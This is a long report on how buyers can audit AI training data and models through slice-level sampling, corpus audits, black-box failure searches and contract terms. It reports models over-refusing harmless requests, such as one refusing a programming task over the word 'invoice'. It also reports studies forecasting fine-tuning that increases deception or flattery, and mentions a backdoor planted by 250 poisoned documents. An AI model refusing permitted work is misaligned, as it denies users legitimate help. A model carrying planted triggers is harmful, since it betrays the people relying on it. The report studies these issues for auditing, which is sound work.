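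These figures assume that each record is a separate piece of evidence. A hundred pages from one website may all have the same fault, so they reveal little about other websites in the slice.

### Why factory sampling passes a bad slice

Manufacturers use a standard method called acceptance sampling to judge a batch from a sample. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularised it, and the US military first used it to test bullets in the Second World War, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. Testing destroyed the bullets, so the military could not test them all, but shipping them untested risked failures in battle. NIST adds that the military's sampling tables later became an American standard and, in 1974, the international standard ISO 2859.

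In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws n items from a batch, called a lot, and accepts the lot if no more than c of them are defective. If the lot's error rate is E, the probability of acceptance is

P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) E^k (1 − E)^(n − k)

where the sum runs from k = 0 to c, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With n = 200 and c = 4, a lot with 1% errors passes about 95% of the time and one with 5% errors passes about 3% of the time.

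Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) proposed using acceptance sampling to check dataset labels in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*. They found that it can cut the sample by up to half compared with estimating the error rate, with the same statistical guarantees, because the inspector only has to decide whether the rate is acceptable.

But the formula uses only one property of the dataset, E. Cases A and B both have an error rate of 1%, so the plan above accepts both 95% of the time, even though one has a slice in which most labels are wrong. A larger sample doesn't help tell them apart, because the number of errors in the sample follows the same distribution in both cases.

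Manufacturing rules deal with this by controlling what goes into a lot. The US Defense Logistics Agency requires each lot to consist of a single type and grade of product, made "under essentially the same conditions". The standards body ASTM adds that the items should be made at essentially the same time. A dataset that combines ten years of text from 40 websites, annotated by 60 people, satisfies neither rule.

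An auditor can follow the rules by treating each slice as its own lot. Catching a very bad slice then takes few records. Suppose the auditor reads ten records from each slice and rejects any slice with two or more errors. This test rejects a slice with 60% errors more than 99% of the time and a slice with 1% errors less than 1% of the time. Lower error rates take more records to detect, since a slice with 10% errors would pass this test about 74% of the time.

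### Choosing the slices

An auditor can sample a slice directly only if the dataset records the feature that defines it. The most useful features are usually the source, annotator, date and language, plus the generating model for synthetic data. In OLMo 2's preference data, removing the pairs that involved any of four generating models greatly reduced harmful answers. If the seller keeps the dataset, the buyer needs a contractual right to choose the slices and have records drawn from them at random.

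The number of records to read grows quickly when an auditor samples every combination of features. Ten sources, ten annotators and ten years make 1,000 combinations, so reading 97 records from each would mean reading 97,000 records. An auditor can read far fewer by drawing one sample by source and then sorting the same records by annotator and by year. This can miss a fault confined to one annotator's work on one source, so a combination that someone already suspects should have its own sample.

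Grouping records by date can reveal a problem that grouping them only by language hides. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) audited the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a collection of web text in more than a thousand languages. They found that 1.4 million of its 26.5 million documents (5.3%) came from a content farm, a network of machine-generated pages on free hosting services. The farm was almost absent before 2022 but made up 38.7% of the Slovak documents in one crawl from 2023.

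They also compared ways of choosing 300 documents for a language model to read. One sample was random. The others came from documents with low language-identification scores, documents that identification programs assigned to different languages, and documents with many near-duplicates. The model proposed rules for finding defective documents, and a native speaker checked a sample of the documents that many of these rules selected.

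The random sample of 300 documents was enough to find the content farm, since it would contain about 16 of the farm's documents. But documents that switch between Czech and Slovak made up only 0.17% of the collection, so a random sample of 300 would contain at least one only about 40% of the time. All of these documents were among the 3.1% on which the identification programs disagreed, so a random sample of 300 from that group would contain about 16 of them.

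The sample with low language scores led to four confirmed rules, compared with two for the random sample. An AI agent that chose its own documents and could run searches produced two or three confirmed rules per run, at more than twice the cost. Šuppa and colleagues ran each sampling strategy only once, so these small differences don't show which strategy is best. The results suggest using both random and targeted samples, because a targeted sample can find small slices only where someone expects trouble.

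The agent proposed a rule for a supposed network of machine-translated pages, and a native speaker's check was essential to test it. The speaker found a defect in only one of the 14 documents checked, while two of 25 were defective in a random control sample. Without the control, an auditor could mistake the ordinary error rate for evidence of such a network.

An auditor can use a confirmed rule to count matching documents in the whole collection. The Slovak rules used information already stored with each document, such as the web address, and checking all 26.5 million documents took under a second. Having a language model read every document would have cost between $12,000 and $90,000. But Šuppa and colleagues don't know how many similar documents the rules miss, and the counts leave those out.

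Reading the same number of records from every slice gives small slices more weight than they have in the dataset. The auditor can recover the dataset's average quality by weighting each slice's quality q_g by its share of the dataset p_g, so that Q = Σ p_g q_g, but should still report each slice separately.

### A test for uneven quality

Suppose a dataset has ten sources of equal size, and a buyer will accept up to 3% wrong labels. An auditor reads 200 records from each source and finds two errors in each of nine sources and 22 in the tenth, for a total of 40 errors in 2,000 records. The pooled error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 2.7%, so the dataset passes.

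A chi-square test asks whether the sources differ by more than chance would explain. If they all had the same error rate, we would expect four errors and 196 correct labels in each. The test adds up the squared gaps between the observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

- The errors contribute 9 × (2 − 4)²/4 + (22 − 4)²/4 = 9 + 81 = 90.
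- The correct labels contribute 9 × (198 − 196)²/196 + (178 − 196)²/196 ≈ 1.8.

The chi-squared statistic is about 92, with 9 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of sources. If all the sources had the same error rate, the statistic would exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time and would almost never reach 92.

The usual advice is to have at least five expected errors per source, and here there are four. That hardly matters with a result this extreme. If the result were less extreme, the auditor could shuffle the 40 errors among the 2,000 records thousands of times and count how often the statistic is at least as large as the observed one.

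The test shows that quality is uneven but not which source is responsible, though here the counts clearly point to the tenth. Its error rate is 11%, with a 95% interval of 7.4% to 16.1% by the Wilson method, which works better than the simple formula when errors are rare. But the auditor picked this source because it looked worst, and the worst of ten results is often partly bad luck. To correct for this, the auditor can divide the interval's allowed 5% chance of missing the true rate by ten, which widens the interval to 6.2% to 18.7%. Even the lower end is twice the buyer's limit, so a report that gave the worst source and its interval next to the 2% average would have stopped the purchase.

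The more slices an auditor checks, the more of them will look bad by chance. Suppose 100 annotators all have a true error rate of 1%, and an auditor reads 200 records from each. About five of the annotators will have five or more errors in their sample by chance. With the correction from the previous section, the significance level is 0.05% per annotator, so the auditor would flag only annotators with at least nine errors. But that threshold would catch an annotator with a true error rate of 3% only about 15% of the time.

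The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. For each slice, the auditor computes a p-value, the probability of finding at least as many errors as were observed if the slice's true error rate were no higher than the permitted rate. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than (its rank / m) × 5%, and flags the corresponding slice and all those before it. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices to 5%, instead of limiting the chance of any false alarm.

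The milder method suits a first screening because a false alarm only requires another sample, while a miss can leave a bad slice in the data. The auditor should then read fresh records from the flagged slices and estimate each slice's error rate from those records alone.

### The audit of 205 language collections

Kreutzer and colleagues carried out the best-known audit of this kind, whose results for OSCAR appeared in the first section. They audited 205 sets of text, each covering one language or language pair in one of five large collections. From each set they took up to 100 random lines, close to the 97 needed for a 10-point margin of error. The 51 volunteers they recruited marked each line as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all, and for paired texts they could also mark a wrong translation. The volunteers flagged offensive and pornographic content separately.

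| Collection | Sets checked | Lines checked | Correct, weighted by size | Correct, all sets equal | Sets less than half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 8,037 | 53.5% | 29.3% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 2,214 | 83.0% | 76.1% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 1,997 | 50.6% | 23.7% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 3,517 | 98.7% | 87.2% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 5,314 | 92.7% | 72.4% | 9 |

The volunteers read about 21,000 lines out of roughly 18 billion. That was enough to show that 87 of the 205 sets were less than half correct, and in 15 they found no correct lines. A random sample of the same size would have missed most of this. In mC4, for example, more than 63% of sentences are in eight large languages, and the text in all eight was nearly perfect.

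A native speaker could check 100 good English lines in under two minutes, while checking well-formed text in an unfamiliar language could take two hours. Many volunteers didn't speak the language they were checking. In a comparison on part of CCAligned, non-speakers agreed with speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was correct, but only 66% of the time on which of the six categories it belonged to. Non-speakers can therefore identify a dataset full of bad lines, but they are less reliable at identifying what is wrong with them.

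Kreutzer and colleagues also compared their audit results with the performance of a translation model trained on CCAligned, WikiMatrix and similar data. Across 21 languages, translation quality had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct lines, 0.66 with the amount of data, and 0.73 with the product of the two, which estimates how many good sentences each language had. This suggests that the data quality measured by the audit affects translation performance, but the evidence is a correlation across languages, and they did not retrain the model on cleaned data.

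### What newer collections have done

Some dataset builders now run such an audit before release. Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023), in *MADLAD-400*, inspected 20 documents in each of 498 languages, most of which they did not speak. They dropped 79 languages and added filters for the faults they had noticed. Twenty documents are enough to identify a language that is mostly noise, but if 10% of a language's documents have a fault, there is a 12% chance that none of them will appear in the sample.

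*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a check that divided each language's documents further, by the organisation that crawled them and the age of the crawl. Speakers of each language read 50 documents from every group without knowing which group each document came from, so their expectations about the source could not influence the labels.

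Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), in *HPLT 3.0*, had speakers of 23 languages read between 50 and 1,000 documents each from the next version of the collection. They reported a 95% interval for the rate of each fault in each language. Most languages had few documents in the wrong language, but between 66% and 75% of the Bosnian text was in another language, mostly Serbian.

An interval like this accounts only for sampling error. For Czech, the reported interval for the share of unnatural text was 24% to 30%, but one annotator marked 34% as unnatural and another only 1%. Reading more documents would narrow the interval but would not resolve the disagreement. An auditor should have two people label some of the same records and should report how often they agree, especially for a fault as vague as "unnatural".

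The 23 languages are also a small part of a collection that covers nearly 200, and they do not include Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) applied the method of Kreutzer and colleagues to 100 Lombard examples from HPLT 3.0 and found only 12 usable, which implies a true share between about 7% and 20%. Much of the rest was in related languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese. In NLLB, which has 8.7 million supposed Lombard–English pairs, one of the 100 pairs they checked was usable. A buyer who needs a particular language, source or patient group should therefore ask for the results for that slice, because good results for other slices are little evidence of its quality.

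### Predicting harm before training

Error rates don't show what a model will learn from the records. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI system could predict this by reading a fine-tuning dataset before anyone trained on it. For a given model and dataset, the system estimates the probability that fine-tuning will increase a particular failure, such as deception or flattery, more than harmless training data would.

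The system works in three steps:

1. An auditor, GPT-5, searches a dataset of 1,000 records, reads about 100 to 200 of them and writes a short report on any harmful patterns.
2. Another language model reads the report and some of the records, then scores how consistently the data pushes towards each failure.
3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines the score for the failure in question and the highest score for any failure with two other figures. These are how often that failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the model showed it before training.

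Chen and colleagues fitted the regression on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, with datasets that were not used to fit it. Its AUROC (the same measure as the AUC in the medical studies) was 0.801 across 426 predictions. Leading language models given a direct prompt and 100 of the records scored between 0.48 and 0.65, while guessing would score 0.5.

Much of the success came from information outside the dataset. The other two figures gave an AUROC of 0.736 without any reading of the records. Reading the records mattered more for judging which of two datasets is more likely to cause a given failure, as a buyer must, and raised the AUROC for that comparison from 0.70 to about 0.80.

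Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to help a classifier remove 244 of 1,000 records from UltraChat, a real collection of conversations used for fine-tuning. On multiple-choice questions, all four models tested were less misaligned than when trained on all the records, although three of the four reductions were tiny. Compared with removing 244 records at random, filtering by forecast was better for two models but worse for GPT-4.1.

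The researchers also had another AI system hold 1,500 long conversations with each version of GPT-4.1 and rate how concerning its behaviour was from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning on the filtered data raised this score by 0.09 points, compared with 0.13 for the unfiltered data, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The forecasts are a reason to look harder at a dataset, but there is little evidence yet that filtering with them makes a model behave better in open conversation. The datasets were also small, at about 1,000 records each. An auditor who reads 200 records would see about a fifth of a dataset that size, but a far smaller share of a collection of billions.

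### What sampling cannot find

No practical sample will reliably find a tiny subgroup that matches no recorded feature. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor shared a trigger phrase, but an auditor who doesn't know the phrase can't search for it. These documents made up only 1.6 of every million, so the auditor would have to inspect about 1.9 million random documents for a 95% chance of seeing one. The auditor would then have to recognise a single page of gibberish as part of an attack, in a web collection that contains plenty of ordinary gibberish.

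An auditor who reads every record can still miss bad examples that look harmless one at a time. Chen and colleagues built some of their datasets from answers that a safety monitor had failed to flag. In one test, they mixed harmless answers with flattering business advice and deliberately weak coding help. A classifier that read all 1,000 records caught 21% of the flattering business advice but only 2% of the weak coding answers, or 9% with a more neutral prompt. A single brief or mediocre coding answer is unremarkable, and the fault is that such answers recur across 250 records. Other harmful datasets, like the farm-animal advice that Bakman and colleagues used, contain no bad records at all.

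## What can a buyer check with access only to the finished model?

A buyer who can't read the training data can still test the model and check its answers to find kinds of cases it gets wrong. These tests usually can't show that bad records caused the errors, because scarce data, a shortcut the model learned or a badly placed threshold can produce the same ones.

### What each kind of access reveals

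In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its trained parameters, and the trained model. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the settings and starting values, so nobody can predict a product's behaviour from its data alone. They conclude that an auditor needs at least black-box access, which means choosing the inputs and seeing the outputs. They compare this to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. Black-box testing gives direct evidence about the product, but not about how carefully the developer checked the data.

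Many buyers have access to slightly more than the finished model. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a company using someone else's model typically has grey-box access, which means it holds the logs, the system prompts and any documents the model looks up, but not the parameters or training data. In the paper's example, a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can search its own records for a corrupted document or a malicious prompt, but only the model's developer can test whether poisoned fine-tuning data was to blame.

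An offer of "white-box" access may not include the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include training data in the term, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it only for a model's parameters, activations and design. That report puts training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, and describes outsiders' access to it as highly limited.

Membership inference means estimating from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) presents a method that needs only text outputs. It measures how closely the model's continuations of a text match the real ending. It worked less well on more recent models such as GPT-4o.

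Even a close match rarely proves that a model was trained on a particular text. According to *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024), proof requires knowing how often the test would wrongly flag a text the model had never seen, and outsiders can't estimate this without knowing how the developer collected the data. The exceptions are when someone planted random strings or a watermark in the text beforehand, or when the model reproduces the text itself. Such proof would also be of limited use to a buyer worried about a bad slice, because it would show that a record was in the training data but not how many similar records were wrong.

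### Searching for habits that nobody meant to teach

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues examine how correct training data can teach unwanted habits. Post-training turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. Developers assemble its training data from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. Each chunk also has incidental features. For example, if formal wording appears mostly in a coding dataset, a model may learn to answer formal questions with code. As in conditional misalignment, a cue triggers the behaviour, but the training records need not be harmful.

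Their search tool, SURF, looks for such habits using only black-box access:

1. The tester describes a kind of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right.
2. The program draws up to five attributes from a long list, such as "the query is in Russian", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. A typical round produces 360 prompts.
3. The model under test answers, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
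4. The program keeps the prompts with the highest scores and totals the scores for each attribute behind them. In the next round, it draws attributes with high totals more often.

SURF recombines attributes, so it can reach prompts that no tester would think to write. Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel for each failure. They tested Tülu 3, an open model, and six commercial models from late 2025. The table shows the percentage of the 75 final results that were real failures.

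| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Ignoring distress or other needs | Contradicting a correct user | Needless code | Needless maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 12 | 52 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 91 | 39 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 39 | 9 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 63 | 23 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 88 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 60 | 13 | 4 | 24 |
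| Tülu 3 | 97 | 100 | 85 | 47 | 13 |

These figures measure how well the search found failures, not how often users encounter them. Haiku's 100% means that SURF could fill its list with harmless requests that Haiku refused. A low figure may mean that a failure is rare or that the search missed it.

The failures were repeatable. When Murray and colleagues reworded 45 of the top prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version, the models generally still failed tens of percent of the time. Needless maths was again the exception. In one example, Sonnet refused to help with an ordinary programming task, apparently because the names in it included "invoice" and "voucher".

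Some failures depended on tiny differences in wording. Haiku answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" A buyer who tested only one wording would conclude that the model always fails or never does. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the failures SURF found in Claude models, so buyers should test a model with the system prompt they will use. The searches covered only single questions, not long conversations.

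To trace failures back to data, Murray and colleagues built a second tool, TURF, and used it on Tülu 3, whose training data is public. A language model lists ten features of each training prompt and ten of each answer. For a given failure, TURF finds the 1,000 answer features most similar to the faulty part of the response, then counts the prompt features that accompany them. When Tülu 3 produced needless code, 831 of the 1,000 matches came from prompts with formal, elaborate vocabulary. One such word, "elucidate", appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in one coding dataset.

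Such counts are only correlations, and a feature that is common throughout the data would score highly for almost any failure. Retraining gave stronger evidence about Tülu 3's tendency to deny true claims about inventions. About 250 training examples correctly reject false claims, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. Removing these examples, or adding examples that accept true claims, made the retrained models deny fewer true claims. All the retrained models still rejected more than 90% of false claims. Nobody outside the companies can run this test on the commercial models, so the link between those models' failures and particular training data remains an inference.

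### Setting a pass mark for every slice

SURF finds failures but can't measure how common they are in a buyer's own work. To measure that, the buyer needs an acceptance test, a trial on its own cases before the model goes into use. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends testing on local images from a variety of machines, with pass marks set in advance for relevant groups of patients and examinations. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, also recommends testing on local data that wasn't used to develop the model.

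Without a pass mark, a buyer may accept a model on a general impression. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) describes a public-sector system that sorts citizens' proposals by theme. One person involved had expected "a high hit rate" but said the team never defined one. The researchers also found no substantive discussion of whether the system worked equally well for different groups of citizens or styles of writing. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that setting a pass mark involves choices that statistics can't settle, such as whether every relevant subgroup has to meet it.

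A slice-by-slice test could work like this:

1. List the slices that matter, including any with a feature that might act as a shortcut or trigger.
2. Collect recent local cases, with extra cases from rare slices.
3. Have experts label them without seeing the original labels or the model's answers.
4. Set a pass mark and a minimum number of cases for each slice before running the model.
5. Report the worst slice with its confidence interval, next to the average.

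### When is a gap larger than chance?

Suppose a hospital tests a model on collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain. It catches 92% of the cases with a drain and 84% of those without. Bissoto and colleagues used a standard test for comparing two such rates:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases, and r is the rate for both slices combined. With 100 cases in each slice, r is 0.88 and

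z = 0.08 / √(0.88 × 0.12 × 0.02) ≈ 1.74

If the model were equally good on both slices, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The same gap is more convincing with more cases:

| Cases in each slice | Caught with a drain | Caught without a drain | 95% interval for the rate without a drain | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 | 84 | 75.6% to 89.9% | 8% |
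| 200 | 184 | 168 | 78.3% to 88.4% | 1.4% |
| 300 | 276 | 252 | 79.4% to 87.7% | 0.3% |

With 200 cases per slice, the gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But if this is one of ten comparisons, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.5%, and only the result with 300 cases is significant.

The hospital also needs to know whether the model does well enough on the weaker slice. If the pass mark is 80%, the 84% rate is above it, but all three intervals extend below it. At the same rate, the hospital would need about 400 cases for the whole interval to be above the pass mark.

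A buyer can work out the minimum number of cases before collecting any. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between 92% and 84%, each slice needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.84 × 0.16) / 0.08² ≈ 255

cases. With the correction for ten comparisons, this rises to about 430. For very small slices, the usual interval formula is unreliable too. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and the intervals in the table use the Wilson method instead.

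Only patients who have the condition count towards measuring the share of cases a model catches, so even a very large test can include too few of them. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a Google system on the records of 45,602 women in London. They compared two human readers with one human reader plus the AI, and readers settled disputed cases in both arms. The arm with AI caught 49.2% of cancers and the human arm 48.0%. Both rates are low because they count cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. But only 723 of the women had cancer, and 25 of the 29 subgroups included fewer than 300 of them.

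In images from Siemens machines, the share of cancers caught was 5.7 percentage points lower in the arm with AI. This subgroup had only 35 cancers, so the gap is equal to two cancers, and its 95% interval runs from −14.3 points to zero. The result doesn't establish a weakness, but a serious one remains possible.

*KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict patients' risks, reports a similar shortage. In its simulations, a test with 8,000 patients per group detected a five-point gap 73% of the time, but the median subgroup in its benchmark had 308 patients.

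A subgroup with too few cases should count as unresolved, as *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends. In that paper's tests, its method confirmed a planted gap of 15 percentage points in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five people and about 95% when it had 120. A buyer can collect more cases, combine the subgroup with similar ones, or keep a person in charge of those cases until there is enough evidence.

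### Pairs of prompts that differ in one feature

A buyer testing a language model can often avoid the shortage of cases by writing pairs of prompts that differ only in a suspect feature. Murray and colleagues suspected that LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, made Tülu 3 try to use a Python tool it can't run. In one of the model's maths datasets, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX and 65% of answers use that tool. Adding LaTeX to other maths questions, without changing their meaning, increased the model's attempts to use the tool by 50% and lowered its accuracy.

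They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of a different part of the training data. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The accuracy of Qwen2, a model from another developer, barely changed, so the new format had not simply made the questions harder.

Pairs also make small differences easier to detect. Suppose a model gets 340 of 400 questions right in their plain form and 322 right with the feature added. If these were two separate sets of questions, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. But suppose the feature turned 30 right answers wrong and 12 wrong answers right. The other 358 questions had the same result both times and so say nothing about the feature. If the feature had no effect, we would expect about as many changes in each direction, and

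z = (30 − 12) / √(30 + 12) ≈ 2.8

corresponds to a chance probability of about 0.5%.

Almost any edit can change some answers, so a buyer also needs a harmless edit for comparison. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested a language model on 919 medical case descriptions. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answers about as often as rewording one sentence did; the rate for one of these edits was 14.9%. Without the reworded versions, a tester could have mistaken the model's general instability for gender bias.

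### When the evidence misleads

A careful test can give a badly wrong answer if it uses data from the wrong population. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Californian data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The gap between the shares of men and women it predicted to be high earners was 0.01 in California, but measurements with data from other states were off by an average of about 0.13. With data from Utah, Wyoming or four other states, an auditor would have reached the wrong conclusion about the model.

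One proposed remedy is for the supplier to run the model on its own data and release the results, protecting privacy by adding noise or by releasing artificial records with the same statistical patterns. This shows how the model treats the supplier's population, but the buyer's population may differ, and the auditor has to trust the supplier to use the right data. The buyer can avoid both problems by testing the model on recent cases from its own work.

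Suppliers may also choose evidence that makes the model look better than it is. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) show in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* that a supplier who picks the sample can make an unfair system look fair, sometimes while passing statistical checks that the sample is representative. The most effective safeguard they found is a large sample, which limits how much manipulation can go undetected. They also advise auditors to combine several checks, restrict the supplier's freedom to choose the sample, and, where possible, get access to the full dataset or further samples for comparison.

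A supplier who recognises the test cases can change the model's answers to them. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate that altering two answers out of 400 can hide a gap of one percentage point between two groups of equal size. They cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then deleted the ones those searches would find.

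One defence is to include cases whose true outputs the auditor already knows, perhaps from an ordinary customer account. If a supplier alters a share s of the answers and can't recognise the k known cases, the chance of catching at least one change is about

1 − (1 − s)^k

With 50 known cases, a buyer has only a 22% chance of catching a supplier that alters two answers in 400 (0.5%), but a 92% chance of catching one that alters 5%. Godinot and colleagues therefore make the supplier answer a much larger pool of cases and use cryptography to hide which ones count. The supplier then has to alter many more answers to hide the same gap. A buyer without such a system can at least keep its test cases private and mix them with normal requests.

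### What to track after purchase

A model that passes can get worse later. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that suppliers may update a model without telling customers, which may make earlier results impossible to reproduce. A buyer should record the model version with every result, and rerun the acceptance test and matched pairs after each update and at regular intervals.

The slices most worth tracking are those that barely passed or remained unresolved, those where a mistake would do the most harm, and new ones, such as images from a newly installed scanner. Each slice's share of cases also needs tracking, because a weak slice that grows from 1% to 10% of cases does ten times as much damage even if the model hasn't changed.

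The American College of Radiology recommends monitoring performance by subgroup and logging each time a doctor accepts, rejects or overrides the model's output. It also advises hospitals to decide who can switch a model off and to consider rules for when to do so, for example if doctors keep overriding it for children. A cluster of overrides can point to a subgroup that nobody had listed. But doctors override only the mistakes they notice, so false alarms will tend to show up sooner than missed disease.

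To measure accuracy in daily use, a buyer also needs correct answers to compare with the model's outputs, and these may arrive late or never. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* notes that clinical labels can be delayed, subjective or inconsistently recorded. The American College of Radiology (2026) runs a registry, Assess-AI, that compares models' outputs with labels that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports. This is much cheaper than having experts read the images again, but the reports can leave out known findings. If the radiologist saw the model's output before writing the report, the report may also repeat the model's mistake. A buyer should therefore have experts regularly relabel a sample of cases from each important slice, including cases the model did not flag.

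A rare failure can take months to appear. Suppose a hospital takes 2,000 chest X-rays a month, 0.5% of them belong to a subgroup the model handles poorly, and a fifth of those show the disease. That makes two relevant cases a month. If the model misses 30% of them, the hospital can expect 0.6 misses a month and would need five months to have a 95% chance of at least one. Collecting 100 relevant cases to measure the miss rate would take more than four years, so hospitals with the same product would learn much faster by pooling their results.

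Someone also has to discover each miss. In the study by Warren and colleagues, 371 of the 723 cancers were found only after the screening round the system was tested on, either through symptoms or at the next screening about three years later. A hospital that started using such a system today would have to wait about three years to count all the cancers the system missed.

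## What should a buyer require in documents and contracts?

A hospital may have to wait years to count the cases a model misses, so it relies heavily on what the supplier discloses and promises before the sale. Most laws and official guidance call for good data in general terms, and suppliers publish few results for separate subgroups. A buyer who wants figures for each subgroup usually has to require them in the contract.

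### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 10 of the AI Act sets quality criteria for the data behind high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. These duties don't apply yet because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that lawmakers rejected a proposal to make the dates depend on whether technical standards were ready, so the dates are fixed.

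Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text of the Act. Training, validation and test data must be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Where applicable, their statistical properties must also suit the groups of people on whom the system will be used. Developers have to look for biases and gaps in the data and account for the place and setting of use.

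An average alone is unlikely to satisfy all of this, because nobody can show that data represent a group without figures for that group. But the article sets no maximum error rate, and it doesn't require a separate rate for each source, annotator or scanner. It also lets a developer meet the criteria with a combination of datasets, so the developer could argue that a good dataset makes up for a poor one.

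Buyers will also see only part of the evidence, because the detailed technical documentation is for authorities and the bodies that certify products. A buyer gets the instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people. The Act's requirements may shrink further for AI in regulated products, because the European Commission can limit them where existing product law already gives equal protection. It has until August 2027 to specify where that applies. A hospital that signs a contract now should therefore not rely on Article 10.

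### Model clauses and public guidance

A public buyer in the EU can make similar duties binding today. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a contract attachment template that commits the supplier to most of Article 10. It is a working document, not an official position. The Commission's page *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also offers a lighter version for systems that aren't high-risk.

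The full version lets the buyer audit the supplier once a year and after any "substantial modification", interview staff, visit the premises and appoint an independent auditor. The supplier must hand over its datasets on request unless an annex sets different terms. The buyer also receives the technical documentation, which must cover where the data came from, how it was labelled and how accurate the system is for specific groups.

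But the annex for required accuracy is blank, and a buyer who writes only "95%" there has required only average accuracy. The definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the supplier did not plan in its original assessment and that affect compliance or the system's purpose, so a supplier could retrain the model every month as planned without triggering an extra audit. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticises the 2025 update as minor and says the accompanying commentary offers buyers little help in applying the clauses.

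US federal guidance concentrates on testing the finished system. Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, requires contracts to let agencies evaluate an AI system regularly. In independent evaluations, an agency must use its own test data, which should resemble real cases and stay hidden from the vendor. The memo encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before they release a new version, or return to the old version if the new one falls short. It does not ask for training-data quality or results by slice, so a good average on the agency's own cases would satisfy it. (A companion memo adds risk-management practices for high-impact uses.)

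In the Australian government's technical standard for AI, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 16* requires agencies to define criteria for data quality, but an agency could comply with a single accuracy figure. The standard only recommends the steps most likely to expose a subgroup of bad data, such as clustering similar records, cross-tabulating categories and having several people label the same data independently.

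The NHS's *Avoiding algorithmic bias* (2023) lists questions that British health buyers may ask a developer. Do the data contain enough information on each population group? Do they include enough marginal cases? How much information is missing? A developer needs figures for each group to answer the first question properly, but the guidance sets no threshold for any group.

It also refers developers to STANDING Together, a set of recommendations on diversity, inclusivity and generalisability in health data. An average can't show diversity, so a supplier that claims to follow these recommendations should be able to produce figures by group. Other suppliers may cite ISO/IEC 5259, a series of international standards on data quality for machine learning. The buyer should ask these suppliers which measures they used and on which slices, because an error rate can cover a whole dataset or only part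 of it.

### What suppliers disclose now

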